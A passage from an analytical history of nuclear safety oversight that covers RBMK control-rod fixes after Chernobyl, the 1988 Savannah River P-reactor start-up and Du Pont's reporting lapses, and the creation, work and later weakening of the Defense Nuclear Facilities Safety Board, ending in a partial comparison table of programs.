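Some doubt remains about how the power surge began. In 1990 the chief designer's institute, which had an interest in the result, calculated that the rods alone would not have damaged the fuel, and looked for another trigger, such as failing pumps. The commission pointed out that the calculations were very sensitive to small differences in how power had been distributed beforehand. The advisers concluded that the rods were probably decisive, but that a shutdown system that could add power was unacceptable whether or not it had started this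 accident.

### What changed, and how long it took

Within about six weeks of the explosion, Soviet officials announced a first set of changes for all RBMKs. The other changes are known from what they had told the IAEA's advisers by November 1992, and most have no exact date.

| Feature | Before the accident | After it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rod position | fully withdrawn | 1.2 m inside the core, except short rods | announced by early June 1986 |
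| Margin requiring shutdown | 15 rods | 30 rods | announced by early June 1986 |
| Normal margin | 26–30 rods | 43–48 rods | announced by early June 1986 |
| Extra fixed absorbers | 1 in Unit 4 | 30, later 80 or more | from June 1986 |
| Time for full insertion | 18 s | 12 s | by November 1992 |
| Separate fast shutdown system | none | 24 rods, removing over two dollars in under 2.5 s | by November 1992 |
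| Rod design | water below the graphite | no water column, longer absorbers | by November 1992 |
| Fuel enrichment | 2.0% | 2.4% | under way by November 1992 |
| Lowest steady power | no limit | 700 MW of heat | by November 1992 |

Some of these changes had significant drawbacks. Each fixed absorber replaces a fuel assembly, so 80 of them occupy about 5% of the fuel channels. But engineers only had to reset the switches that stopped the rods at the top to keep them 1.2 metres inside the core, which nearly eliminated the 1.25 metres of water that made the rods dangerous.

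The fix for the rods, the new limit of June 1986, came about 29 months after the Kurchatov Institute's warning letter of December 1983. The reactor exploded 28 months after the letter. The fix came more than nine years after the chief designer's proposal of February 1977. The fast shutdown system took even longer, arriving at least ten and a half years, and perhaps as many as seventeen, after the Leningrad accident.

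The US Navy issued its certification rules 31 months after Thresher's first pipe failure. The Soviet Union took about as long to limit the rods, and both acted only after a disaster. But the Navy had to inspect thousands of joints to find the bad ones, while the RBMK's designers knew that every reactor of the type had the defect and had already worked out how to control it.

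## The Savannah River weapons reactors

Two weeks after Chernobyl exploded, the US energy secretary, John Herrington, asked the national academies of science and engineering to examine the DOE's large reactors. Like the RBMK, these reactors belonged to an agency that set its own safety rules, and some of them made material for nuclear weapons. Five of these weapons reactors stood at Savannah River in South Carolina. The chemical company Du Pont had built them for the government in the 1950s and still ran them, but by 1988 only three, P, K and L, remained in use.

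The reactors' most urgent product was tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the explosive power of a warhead. Half of any stock of tritium decays in 12.3 years, so the government has to keep replenishing the supply in its weapons. *Perils of Aging US Weapons Plants Stir Outrage and Fear* (Goodwin and Powell, 1988) cites Pentagon sources who warned of a critical shortage by the summer of 1989. Herrington conceded that the department had often overlooked safety to keep production on schedule.

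The Savannah River reactors did not need the NRC licence that civilian power reactors need. The DOE set their safety requirements, judged whether Du Pont met them, and depended on Du Pont for its tritium. Naval Reactors also combined these roles, but it had engineers who could redo a contractor's analysis. The DOE had so few such engineers that Peach told Congress the contractors appeared to be in control.

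In *No "Runaway," No Cover-Up at Savannah River*, Remick (1988) writes that Du Pont had no obvious profit motive for taking risks, since it had never received a fee for running the plant. Remick was vice-chairman of both the plant's safety advisory committee and the NRC's panel of reactor experts. He knew military and civilian reactors well, but he wrote the article to defend a plant he had been advising for years.

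### The start-up of August 1988

On 10 April 1988 operators shut down the P-reactor so that engineers could check its protection against earthquakes. The work took four months instead of the expected two weeks. The reactor already held about 70% of the tritium it was supposed to make before its next unloading, and no Savannah River reactor had been idle for so long with so much tritium inside. Late on 6 August the manager of the DOE's local office approved a restart. His staff had checked the earthquake repairs, but nobody had considered how the four-month shutdown had changed the core.

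Operators first set the shorter control rods, which kept the power even across the core, then started the reactor by slowly withdrawing the full-length rods. An indicator showed the position of the full-length rods in units that fell as the rods came out. A Du Pont engineer had predicted that the reactor would become critical at 1,700 units. GAO's chronology gives the main events of the next two days.

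- **7 August, 11:10 a.m.** The rods reached 1,700 units, but the reactor was not critical. The supervisor and the engineer discussed this briefly and continued the start-up while the engineer went back over his calculation.
- **Noon.** The reactor became critical at 700 units.
- **7 p.m.** The control room supervisor mentioned the missed prediction in his regular Sunday call to the superintendent of operations, who did not think it was a safety issue.
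- **8 August, 8:10 a.m.** The reactor reached 890 megawatts, 90% of its authorised power. The DOE had already limited the reactors to about half their design power because of doubts about their emergency cooling.
- **4 p.m.** Power was falling, so the staff decided to pull out some of the shorter rods as well.
- **9 August, 2:30 a.m.** Power was still falling. The shift's supervisor telephoned a technical supervisor at home, who told him to keep pulling rods.
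- **4:50 a.m.** The full-length rods had reached their permitted limit and power was down to 20 megawatts. The operators shut the reactor down.

The gap of 1,000 units equaled about $4 of reactivity. Above $1, power can multiply in a fraction of a second. The missing $4 meant that something in the core was absorbing far more neutrons than expected. If the reactor had suddenly regained that reactivity, power would have risen too fast for anyone to prevent serious damage.

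A reactor that is unexpectedly hard to start is less alarming than one that starts too easily. The superintendent justified continuing by telling investigators that he knew of nothing that could hide so much reactivity or make it reappear. But the fact that he could not explain the missing reactivity was no reason to believe it would not return.

Experience at the plant may have made the gap seem less serious. Peach said it was about one and a half times as large as any before it, which puts the previous record at around $2.70. It was also almost three times the unexplained gap that would force a commercial reactor to shut down, which puts the commercial limit at roughly $1.40. Savannah River had therefore already seen a gap nearly twice the commercial limit. The control room operators thought that missing a prediction was not unusual. Portsmouth's officers had similarly taken comfort from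 Thresher's earlier dives.

Commercial reactors had written rules that required staff to compare the predicted and actual reactivity and, if the difference was too large, to follow set steps, such as not raising power until they understood it. Savannah River had no such rule. Du Pont argued that its slow, methodical start-up made the comparison unnecessary. Withdrawing the rods slowly gives operators time to respond when power starts to rise, but it does not show them what is absorbing the neutrons. A rule like the commercial one would have stopped the start-up by noon on 7 August, even if nobody could explain the difference.

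### What the calculation left out

Tritium decays into helium-3, which absorbs slow neutrons nearly eight times as readily as uranium-235 does. Little helium-3 builds up in a running reactor, because it turns back into tritium when it absorbs a neutron. During a shutdown, there are too few neutrons to remove it. Physics Today's *DOE Wants New Weapons Reactors to Replace Aging, Troubled Ones* gives tritium's decay rate as 5.5% a year. Over four months, about 1.8% of the tritium in the P-reactor would have become helium-3 (5.5% × 4 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.8%). Du Pont later calculated that this had lowered reactivity by about $2.

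Helium-3 was the explanation the superintendent had been unable to think of. It lowers reactivity while a reactor is idle, and the reactivity gradually returns after restart as neutrons convert the helium-3 back into tritium.

Other mistakes in the engineer's prediction accounted for roughly the other $2. He had miscalculated how much xenon and samarium, another fission product that absorbs neutrons, remained from earlier operation, and had left out three control rods that were still in the reactor. A colleague checking the prediction might also have missed the helium, but would have had a good chance of noticing the omitted rods.

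No colleague had checked the prediction. Du Pont required a second person to review the calculation when a start-up involved new fuel or other new material. Nobody had put anything new into this core, and the rule did not allow for a core that changed by itself. After the event, Du Pont planned to require a reviewed calculation for every start-up at all its reactors, which would also cover similar effects that nobody had thought of yet.

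The missing reactivity also explains why the power faded on the second day. As xenon accumulated in the restarted core, the operators needed to withdraw more control rods, but they had already withdrawn most of them to reach criticality. They could still withdraw the shorter rods, but under their procedures they could do so only slowly, and not fast enough to keep up with the xenon.

### Thirteen hours to a second start

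Du Pont presented its explanation to the DOE's local office at 4 p.m. on 9 August. By then a physicist in Du Pont's laboratory had calculated the effect of the helium, and the company blamed the whole problem on it. A DOE engineer had heard about other errors earlier that day but did not ask how large they were.

The local office's safety branch lacked the expertise to check the physicist's work and accepted it because Du Pont's laboratory and operations staff agreed with each other. Nobody from the DOE had spoken to the physicist, who had not yet written down his method. The DOE's headquarters safety office had representatives at the plant who might have asked about these things, but the local manager had not invited them, which he later called an oversight.

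At the meeting, the DOE told Du Pont that in future it should put a reactor on hold if something unknown happened, and report anomalies sooner. The DOE did not say what counted as an anomaly or set a deadline for changing the procedures. At 6 p.m., 13 hours after the shutdown, the two sides agreed to restart the reactor.

This time it became critical at 630 units, within about 40 of the prediction. Later on 10 August, power rose slightly without warning, and an operator pushed in a control rod to correct it. The DOE's local office estimated the increase at 0.5% to 0.7%, while Remick, who led a subcommittee that investigated it, put it at 2% in 20 seconds. GAO's chronology gives a rate of about 20 megawatts a minute, which over 20 seconds is about 7 megawatts, or 1% of the 720 megawatts the reactor was producing. Remick wrote that the automatic controls would have corrected the increase at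 4% and shut the reactor down at 6%.

So the "power surge" in the headlines was trivial, although its cause was still unknown seven weeks later. Some early reports also confused the two starts. Physics Today reported that the operators had responded to a surge by increasing power, but they had pulled out rods during the first start, while power was falling. The DOE again learned late of the increase, when its local office read Du Pont's daily report the next morning.

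### "Clear and present danger"

The headquarters safety office sent a technical team to Savannah River on 12 August. The team interviewed the staff and found that they would do the same thing if it happened again. On 15 August the local office learned that the unexplained reactivity had been $4, twice the amount Du Pont had explained to it before the restart. The team recommended shutting the reactor down.

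Ernest Baynard, the assistant secretary who ran the safety office, could order a shutdown only if he found a "clear and present danger". He told GAO that on 16 August he had decided the situation met this standard and asked his staff to prepare an order. The team never learned of his decision. Its members thought officials in Washington wanted a compromise, under which the local office would send Du Pont a letter demanding that it justify its practices. They later said they felt "backed in a corner", and they withdrew their recommendation. When Baynard heard that they had withdrawn it, he dropped the order.

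GAO could not fully reconcile these accounts, because the officials had kept poor records and remembered the same calls differently. According to the safety office's chronology, the team concluded on 16 August that there was no clear and present danger, despite serious inadequacies at the plant. If so, the legal standard may have contributed to the team's withdrawal, along with pressure from colleagues.

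The standard suited visible emergencies, such as a leak or a fire, but not the P-reactor, where the worry was that the staff had raised power without understanding their reactor and expected to do so again. Peach concluded that neither start had endangered workers or the public, but stressed that this was clear only in hindsight. Read strictly, the standard therefore gave Baynard no power to stop the reactor, whereas a representative of Naval Reactors could have halted it on much weaker grounds.

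The DOE sent its letter on 17 August, and Du Pont itself proposed to shut down the reactor while it answered. Nobody ordered the shutdown. Baynard had telephoned the local manager to say that he thought the reactor should be shut down but was not ordering it. The local office told GAO that it had already decided on a shutdown. Officials expected the reactor to be out of service for 48 days. It was still idle in February 1991, when the DOE announced that it would no longer use the P-reactor, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety*.

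Senator John Glenn, who chaired one of the committees that heard Peach's testimony, said the event could have been "another Chernobyl" if the operators had guessed wrong. Remick considered such talk irresponsible. He was right about the small power increase of 10 August, but his article did not mention the missing $4, the part of the event that troubled GAO most.

### The list of 30 incidents

At the same hearing, on 30 September, Congress released a memorandum that a Du Pont supervisor, G. C. Ridgely, had written for his superiors in 1985. It listed the 30 most significant reactor incidents at Savannah River since 1957. In 1960, operators let power rise more than 12 times faster than the safe rate during a restart. In 1970, two fuel rods melted and contaminated the inside of a reactor. Ridgely attributed many of the incidents to "gross procedural violations".

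Another Du Pont engineer, Frederick Christensen, wrote in a memo on retiring in 1981 that in 1965 "one trained man stood between us and disaster." He described how a foreman had tried to stop a leak of cooling water by shutting off the flow to the reactor, and a senior supervisor had prevented him.

The DOE responded that it had not known of the incidents until it investigated the August start-up (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Discloses Accident History at Nuclear Plant*). It withdrew this claim within days, and an assistant secretary acknowledged that Du Pont had reported the incidents to the department and, before that, to the AEC (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988).

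Remick denied a cover-up. He wrote that his committee had recommended a formal effort to learn from past incidents, that Du Pont had drawn up the list in response, and that the committee had discussed it in 1986. Du Pont had also kept a formal system for reporting reactor incidents since 1967 and sent the DOE summaries twice a year. Other records partly support him. Du Pont's staff briefed a National Academy of Sciences committee on the reactors' operating history in October 1986. That committee, which wrote the National Research Council's *Safety Issues at the Defense Production Reactors* (1987), also reviewed incident reports from the DOE and its contractors.

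But many people who should have known about the incidents did not. Goodwin and Powell write that apparently only local and regional managers were told. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC from 1961 to 1971, could not recall hearing of many of the incidents. Robert Seamans, who led the agency that came between the AEC and the DOE, suggested that local officials kept the reports from their superiors to avoid blame, public alarm or doubts about whether the plants could supply enough tritium. He was guessing, but his account fits the DOE's confusion in October 1988, when its leaders had to search their own files to find out what Du Pont had reported over 28 years.

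The records also show that the plant learned poorly from its own incidents. The academies' committee criticised a backlog of about 200 reactor incidents whose causes nobody had identified. Daily reports to the government do little good unless the sender or the recipient works out what went wrong.

Du Pont's chairman, Richard Heckert, pointed out that 26 of the 30 incidents had happened before 1980 and that none had harmed a worker, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials Admit Need for A-Arms Shake-Up* (1988). But the period before 1980 was also much longer. The list averages 1.1 incidents a year from 1957 to 1979 (26 ÷ 23) and 0.7 a year from 1980 to 1985 (4 ÷ 6). The plant also had more reactors running in the earlier years, so the rate for each reactor may hardly have changed. We cannot tell from the list whether the plant became safer, because it has only four incidents from the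 later period and reflects one man's judgement of which incidents mattered.

### A cracked pipe

Du Pont was less forthcoming about a cracked cooling pipe. In October 1987 technicians removed a section of 16-inch steel pipe from the L-reactor. A company researcher described a crack in the section in a memo dated 19 April 1988, but Du Pont did not tell the DOE until mid-December, eight months later. The researcher also wrote that Du Pont was only then compiling a complete history of leaks from its reactors, and that "significant numbers" of similar cracks had appeared in the large pipes of the main cooling systems. If such a pipe breaks, the reactor can lose its coolant.

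A Du Pont spokesman called the memo an informal communication between a researcher and his supervisor, but accepted that it raised a question about reporting. In the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Hid A-Plant Flaws, U.S. Indicates*, unnamed DOE officials said that Du Pont had decided in 1987 to give up the plant because it foresaw a scandal over safety, and had kept this concern from the government. The company had publicly given other reasons, including growing controversy and less protection from lawsuits. The officials offered no document showing Du Pont's motives, and their department had just been heavily criticized for failing to supervise the company. The eight-month delay is much better established, because the memo is dated.

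### Advice left waiting

Years before the August start-up, the DOE's own staff had identified two of the weaknesses behind it. A task force that the department set up after Three Mile Island recommended in 1981 that reactor operators and supervisors learn more about how reactors behave. It also warned that the DOE relied too heavily on contractors to assure it that their work was safe. The DOE's safety office repeated the recommendation about operators and supervisors in October 1986, after finding their knowledge of several subjects below the norm. The office also recommended improving the technical specifications, which set a reactor's operating limits.

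| Problem | First recorded warning | Position in September 1988 | Time from warning to planned fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' knowledge of reactors | March 1981 | full training program due to start in the third quarter of 1989 | more than 8 years |
| Weak technical specifications | October 1986 | revision due in March 1989 | 29 months |
| Reliance on contractors for safety judgements | March 1981 | no date for a fix, after 7½ years | unknown |

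These figures make the program look better than it was, because the dates in the third column were only plans. The new specifications had already been delayed from October 1988, and the Du Pont official in charge of them doubted he would meet the later date. Du Pont had given some extra training in the meantime but had put off the full training program. The reason given for both delays was "higher priority work".

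Peach believed that acting on the advice would have prevented the August events. It is uncertain whether the training would have done so, since even Du Pont's specialists had not thought of helium-3, though better-trained staff might still have recognised that a $4 discrepancy was too large to leave unexplained. A new specification would have been more reliable, provided it included the commercial rule on comparing predictions with results, because operators would have needed only to read a number and stop.

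The DOE owned its reactors and could set its contractor's priorities, whereas the staff of the RBMK plants needed another ministry to change their control rods. In September 1988 Richard Starostecki, a senior official in the DOE's safety office who had come from the NRC, wrote to Baynard that the attitude of some of the department's senior managers to reactor safety resembled the one in the space program before the Challenger accident.

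### The test of January 1989

By January 1989 all three reactors were idle, and the DOE was spending several hundred million dollars on modernising them. It hoped to restart the K-reactor first. On Sunday 22 January the staff ran a routine pressure test on part of that reactor's cooling system. They had to lock several valves open for the test, and afterwards they forgot to let one of them close.

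When the system behaved strangely, operators pumped in more water without first finding out why. The excess water slammed through the pipes and damaged at least one valve. A technician compared the noise to a sonic boom and said he felt the building shake. The P-reactor's operators had responded to falling power in much the same way, by pulling out more rods.

Peterson (1989) reports in *Du Pont Blamed for Reactor Damage* that investigators found more than two dozen other operator errors in tests during the preceding week. Technicians who could not find the proper hardware had secured critical valves with nuts and bolts picked at random from the workshop, then certified that they had used the right parts.

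Plant managers did not report the damage for nearly three days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Management Blamed for A-Plant Errors*, though the investigators put the delay in informing Washington at two days. Starostecki told a Senate committee that new equipment and retraining could not overcome a "fundamental management problem". Westinghouse was due to take over the plant on 1 April but planned to keep nearly all 6,500 employees and replace only about 40 top managers.

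Du Pont had not reported the event immediately because the reactor was not running, nobody was hurt and the damage came to less than $50,000. Five months earlier, the DOE had asked the company to report smaller anomalies sooner but did not define them. The investigators found that several days after the test, Du Pont's managers still had only limited knowledge of what had happened.

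## Outside oversight of the US nuclear weapons plants

On 29 September 1988, President Reagan signed a law creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the first permanent outside overseer of nuclear safety at the weapons plants. The board could enter secret sites and publish recommendations, and the energy secretary had to respond to them. It could not license reactors, fine contractors or order work to stop.

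*Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer 2009) is a history of the Board's first twenty years. The Library of Congress produced it under an agreement with the Board, so it is a better guide to the arguments in Congress than to how well the Board did its job.

### How outsiders got in

GAO's auditors had been pressing for more independent oversight since 1981. Between 1979 and 1987 they wrote 21 reports on the DOE's safety work, many of them for Senator Glenn. They repeatedly pointed out that a safety office inside the department had to compete with production for funding, and that safety tended to lose. Hearings that Glenn began in 1985 revealed that a uranium plant at Fernald, in his own state of Ohio, had leaked more than 230 tons of radioactive material into a river valley over three decades.

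Courts had rarely forced agencies to open secret files, but in 1984 a judge ruled that the Department of Energy (DOE) had to follow hazardous waste laws at its Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. Environmental groups had sued over the plant, which had discharged 2.4 million pounds of mercury. The DOE had argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted it from those laws. The ruling allowed outsiders to enforce them at the weapons plants, but the DOE continued to regulate nuclear safety itself.

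A report that Herrington ordered in 1985 called the department's work on safety, health and the environment "a disgrace". He responded by gathering the scattered staff into the headquarters office that Baynard later ran. After Chernobyl he asked the national academies for a review, and their 16 experts published their findings on 29 October 1987. They concluded that the US weapons reactors, though badly aged, did not share Chernobyl's inherent instability. But they found large gaps in knowledge of the severe accidents, such as a loss of coolant, that civilian plants had to be able to withstand. They also doubted that the reactors' filters would hold back radioactive material in a major accident.

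The academies' committee also criticised the department's dependence on its contractors, describing its management as "a loose-knit system of largely self-regulated contractors".

Outside attention had already changed how the reactors ran. From 1979 to 1986, Savannah River's reactors operated at power levels well above what their emergency cooling could handle in an accident. The department began lowering the power in late 1986, under pressure from the academies' committee and Glenn's.

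### Why the department's own committee was not enough

The academies recommended a standing committee of outside experts, and Herrington set one up in 1987. Its 15 members worked part time under John Ahearne, a former NRC chairman, and most of their work was unclassified. They looked into waste at the Hanford plutonium site in Washington state and unsafe plutonium residues at Rocky Flats in Colorado.

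However, Herrington chose the members and could ignore their advice. The department and its predecessors had ignored expert advice before. In the late 1950s, expert advisers called a containment dome "essential" for Hanford's N-reactor, which opened in 1963 without one. A 1966 report that urged major safety reforms did not become public for 21 years. Ahearne's committee was more open than these earlier advisers and had a secretary more willing to listen, but a later secretary could have appointed more compliant members or ignored the committee.

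### An argument about power

By May 1987 even the DOE accepted that it needed permanent independent oversight. Members of Congress disagreed about how much power to give the overseer.

| Proposal | Overseer | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 783 | the NRC | jurisdiction over the weapons plants |
| H.R. 2047 (Dicks) | one administrator | suspend operations, set limits on radioactive emissions |
| S. 1085 (Glenn) | board of three | recommendations, with some rejections going to the president |
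| Law of September 1988 | board of five | recommendations that the secretary must answer |

The NRC did not want to oversee the weapons plants because it had no experience of weapons production and wished to keep civilian and military nuclear work apart. The Senate Armed Services Committee worried that even Glenn's board could demand expensive repairs to remove tiny risks, or that opponents of nuclear weapons would sue to make it do so. The department might then have to pay to patch old plants when replacing them would be safer. The threat of a tritium shortage made the argument more urgent.

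Supporters of a modest board also pointed to the department's low injury rates and the falling radiation doses among its workers. These figures were relevant to everyday safety but were little help in judging the chance of a reactor accident.

The sharpest disagreement was over publicity. Joseph Salgado, the department's under secretary, argued that a secretary who had to reply in public could not risk dismissing good advice. Glenn was less confident, because much of what the two sides would discuss was classified, and he wanted the president to settle serious disputes. The final law sent a matter to the president only if the danger was severe or imminent, or if the secretary said that budgets or weapons production made a remedy impracticable.

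In ordinary cases, the secretary has a fixed time to accept or reject a recommendation. If he accepts it, he must produce a plan to carry it out. If he rejects it, the Board can reaffirm or revise it, and the dispute goes to Congress. The Board must consider cost and feasibility, and its standard is "adequate protection" of the public, which does not require removing all risk. It can hold hearings, subpoena witnesses and employ up to 100 people. The law exempts the naval reactor program. The Board's first five members had all worked for Rickover or the AEC.

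### The raid on Rocky Flats

The Board did not start work until October 1989. Four months earlier, FBI and Environmental Protection Agency agents had raided Rocky Flats, where the contractor Rockwell made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. Investigators found that the plant had stored waste without a permit, kept inaccurate operating records and failed to give written notice of incidents. Rockwell accepted a plea bargain in 1992. The raid was based on the kind of waste law that the 1984 ruling had applied to the weapons plants, and it exposed Rockwell to criminal penalties that the Board could not impose.

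Plutonium work at Rocky Flats stopped later in 1989. When Board members visited in January 1990, they learned that plutonium had collected in the ventilation ducts. The department later estimated the amount at about 62 pounds (28 kilograms). If enough plutonium gathers in one place, it can start a chain reaction and give nearby workers a dangerous dose of radiation. One DOE official said that this could not happen with less than 400 grams, even on the most cautious assumptions. The ducts held about 70 times that much, although the plutonium was spread over several buildings.

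A panel from the academies had already reported plutonium in one of the plant's exhaust ducts when the Board recommended a cleanup before restart in June 1990. The secretary then set up a program to inspect the ducts and remove the plutonium.

The Board also examined how the department decided that a building was ready to reopen. In September 1991 it complained that officials had reviewed a chemistry laboratory, Building 559, before fixing its known faults. That December Congress gave the Board much stronger powers at Rocky Flats, close to a licensing power for that one plant. No plutonium building there could reopen until the Board found that the public had adequate protection. The department finished a second review of Building 559 in January 1992, and the Board accepted it.

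### Training the operators

The Board's first recommendation, 90-1, dealt with the training of reactor staff, a weakness the department had known about for nine years. In March 1981 a DOE task force had called for better training. Its leader, John Crawford, a former deputy of Rickover's, was a member of the Board by 1990.

- **22 February 1990.** The Board recommended that the DOE define what Savannah River's operators needed to know, compare this with the NRC's requirements for civilian plants, and test every operator and supervisor in writing and orally before restart.
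- **13 July 1990.** The new energy secretary, James Watkins, sent his plan. He was a retired admiral from the nuclear submarine service. The Board found gaps in the plan, and he later sent a supplement to fill them.
- **1990 and 1991.** The department retrained the staff, concentrating on the K-reactor. Board members, staff and consultants spent more than 300 hours watching crews at work in the plant or in a control room simulator.
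- **9 December 1991.** At a public meeting, Crawford said that the crews had become more disciplined, followed procedures better and were approaching the standard of a naval plant.
- **13 December 1991.** Watkins authorised the restart of the K-reactor.

The Board considered the operators ready ten years and nine months after the task force's warning and 22 months after its own recommendation. The Board was not solely responsible, since Watkins also wanted better training and the idle reactors gave crews time for it. But a recommendation that officials had postponed for "higher priority work" now had a public plan, and outsiders came to the control room to check whether it was being followed.

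The DOE never rejected a formal recommendation from the Board in the Board's first two decades, but it did not always fix the problems quickly, and at Hanford the Board had to repeat itself. Hanford kept more than 50 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 tanks, and nobody knew exactly what was in them. The site's contractor thought an explosion unlikely. The Board's experts agreed that the older tanks posed no imminent danger, but their questions revealed a potentially more serious build-up of hydrogen in some of the newer ones. In March 1990 the Board asked for continuous monitoring and a study of the tanks' chemistry. It thought the DOE's plan lacked urgency, so it issued a more detailed recommendation that October. In July 1993 it was still urging the DOE to sample the waste faster.

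### Silenced alarms

Changing how people at Savannah River thought about warnings was harder than adding lessons. In September 1989 Westinghouse, the new contractor, found that someone had disabled an alarm on the P-reactor because it was annoying. The alarm was supposed to warn operators if the cooling pumps malfunctioned, and five other people had known it was off. Department investigators found that many staff were more interested in silencing alarms than in learning what had set them off.

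GAO described the episode in an April 1990 audit. Westinghouse was hiring people from civilian nuclear plants and had published a paper on the attitudes it expected, but it had no plan with tasks and dates for changing attitudes. GAO recommended that the department require such a plan, with ways to measure progress, and consider the plan when setting the company's bonus. It also wanted a plan for the whole department. The problem extended beyond one plant, and inspectors had found that four of six other sites had trouble communicating safety policy to all their staff.

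The DOE replied in October 1990 that it did not need the Savannah River plan, because other documents and the review before restart would cover the subject. GAO's recommendation was eventually closed without being carried out. Unlike the Board, GAO had no procedure for making the secretary produce and defend a plan.

That August, operators drained radioactive cooling water from the K-reactor. They were supposed to watch a sensor that would detect a leak, but they had declared it working when it was not, and nobody looked at it until a DOE representative prompted them. A supervisor said the fault was unimportant, and the operations manager, who was there to oversee the work, seemed to want to carry on. GAO reported this in March 1991 as a sign that the old attitude persisted. The department's observers had at least caught the mistake and kept raising it until the staff acted, whereas in 1988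 the local office had accepted Du Pont's account of the P-reactor within hours.

By the end of 1991, Herbert Kouts, a physicist on the Board, thought the change was real. He said the staff had at first asked why outsiders were bothering people who had run a safe plant for years, but had since become enthusiastic. He based this on repeated visits, but the staff had good reason to show enthusiasm because they knew the Board could delay the plant's restart.

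### Safer plants or closed ones

The K-reactor last ran in 1992, and only briefly. The DOE put it on standby in 1993 and shut it down permanently in 1996. The P-reactor and L-reactor never returned to service, and Rocky Flats never resumed making plutonium cores.

The timing suggests that the Board did not close the reactors, which had all been idle for more than a year when it began work. Safety problems had kept them shut while officials still feared a tritium shortage. By 1991 the Cold War was ending and the department needed far less tritium. GAO reported that existing supplies would last for several years without any reactor, so there was little need for the K-reactor by the time it was ready. Because full production never resumed, nobody can know whether the new habits would have survived the pressure to take shortcuts, which would have been strongest then.

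Critics of strong oversight can point to the expense and delay at the Savannah River reactors. The DOE expected to spend $3.2 billion on restarting and running them between 1989 and 1993. Westinghouse first proposed to restart the K-reactor in September 1990, 15 months before Watkins authorised it. During 1990, reviewers added about 100 items for Westinghouse to settle before the restart. Stress and haste can also cause accidents, and the company's own panel of outside experts feared that the extra work would put too much stress on the organisation.

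The Board added to the paperwork in March 1991 by asking for fuller written reasons whenever the department declared a safety issue resolved. Such records let outsiders check a decision, but they take up engineers' time. Edson Case, one of the Board's first members, worried that a four-year safety evaluation it had recommended for Rocky Flats might become an excuse for putting off urgent repairs.

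Still, much of the delay in restarting the K-reactor came from earlier neglect. In September 1990, 84% of the reactor's preventive maintenance was overdue. Westinghouse developed its test program late, and its workers often had to do the same job several times. Less oversight might have allowed an earlier restart, but the maintenance would still have been overdue. The Board agreed that the reactor could run at 30% of its historical full power, and objected only to going much higher without better evidence about the emergency cooling.

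### Narrower access and empty seats

The Board's influence depended on seeing the plants and having enough members to act. In May 2018 a DOE order restricted its access. The order let officials withhold information about decisions they had not yet made, and it excluded facilities that the department rated as less hazardous. It also defined the public as people beyond a site's boundary, which cast doubt on the Board's role in protecting workers. The Board objected, Congress strengthened the Board's right of access in the defence act for fiscal year 2020, and the department revised the order that year.

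The same act made it harder to keep the Board's seats filled. It stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). The Board lost its quorum of three in early 2025, when its chair retired. Shetty (2025) reports in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* that the acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left that October when his term ended. Patricia Lee, a former executive at Savannah River's laboratory, was then the only remaining member of a board that oversees about 100 facilities at ten sites.

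After a year without a quorum, the Board could offer the department only nonbinding advice, The Spokesman-Review reported. The secretary had always been free to reject the Board's formal recommendations but had to respond to them, whereas he does not have to respond to a letter of advice. In April 2026, for example, *FY26 Shutdown Impact and Lessons Learned* (Lee, 2026) could only advise the department to keep enough federal safety staff at the plants during any future government shutdown.

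Summers did not think the White House wanted to abolish the Board. He told ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication, that he had seen strong signs of support. Both the White House and the House of Representatives had sought a larger budget for the Board, though more money would not fill its vacant seats.

Disputes over access also returned. In January 2026 Lee (2026) told Congress that the secretary had not formally denied any request in the previous six months, but she complained of late responses and problems with access. By the summer, according to Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, the Board's chair had written to Congress that the department had refused to provide unredacted reports, operational databases and schedules of highly hazardous work. Inspectors may not know which day to visit without those schedules.

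The department's own capacity was shrinking too. Defense Daily's *GAO* (2026) reports that federal staff at the department's nuclear weapons agency fell from 1,991 to 1,755 in little more than a year, while the agency's workload reached its highest level since the Cold War. These figures cover all federal staff, so they do not show how many safety specialists left.

At the Nevada weapons site, scientists test plutonium with high explosives about 1,000 feet underground, in amounts and arrangements meant to prevent a self-sustaining chain reaction. Geological faults run through the tunnels and have been known since at least 1989. In 2024 the Board warned that nobody had established whether these faults could still move. One of its engineers feared that an earthquake might topple equipment onto an experiment and set off the explosive. That December the department replied that it was planning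 an investigation. In 2026 the Board said the department had still taken no substantive action, according to Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab*.

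## What separates the programs that learned from those that did not

The programs differed more in how they responded to hazards than in whether they knew about them. In most of the six cases, someone had described the hazard in writing before it did serious harm. The people who run the Nevada test site have known for decades about the faults in its tunnels, and the RBMK's designers knew that its control rods could add power.

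The table rates each program on the four conditions and the three measures of learning. The ratings are rough, and anyone who assigns them already knows how each program turned out.

| | Naval reactors | SUBSAFE | Fort Detrick, to 1969 | RBMK, to 1986 | Savannah River, to 1989 | Weapons plants under the Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent safety authority** | Mixed: representatives can stop work, but the director also designs the reactors | Yes: engineers and the safety office can each halt certification | Mixed: Wedum held up new work but let risky existing work go on | No: the regulator belonged to the state bodies it oversaw | No: safety staff lacked either the skill or the power to stop a reactor | Mixed: DOE observers caught mistakes, but had to press staff to act |
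| **Candid reporting** | Yes: several channels reach the director, despite some false records | Unknown: audited records of work, but few public data on errors | Mixed: systematic records, but not all supervisors encouraged reports | Mixed: designers knew of the rod defect, operators did not | Mixed: Du Pont reported incidents, but was late with a cracked pipe | Mixed: more outside checks, but staff had silenced an alarm |
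| **Technical culture** | Yes: long training, and engineers who can redo a contractor's analysis | Mixed: strict proof of work, but complacency by the mid-1980s | Mixed: safety staff tested routine work, but some supervisors resisted | Mixed: physicists found the defect, but many thought it would never matter | No: staff raised power without explaining a $4 gap | Mixed: retrained crews, with lapses in 1990 |
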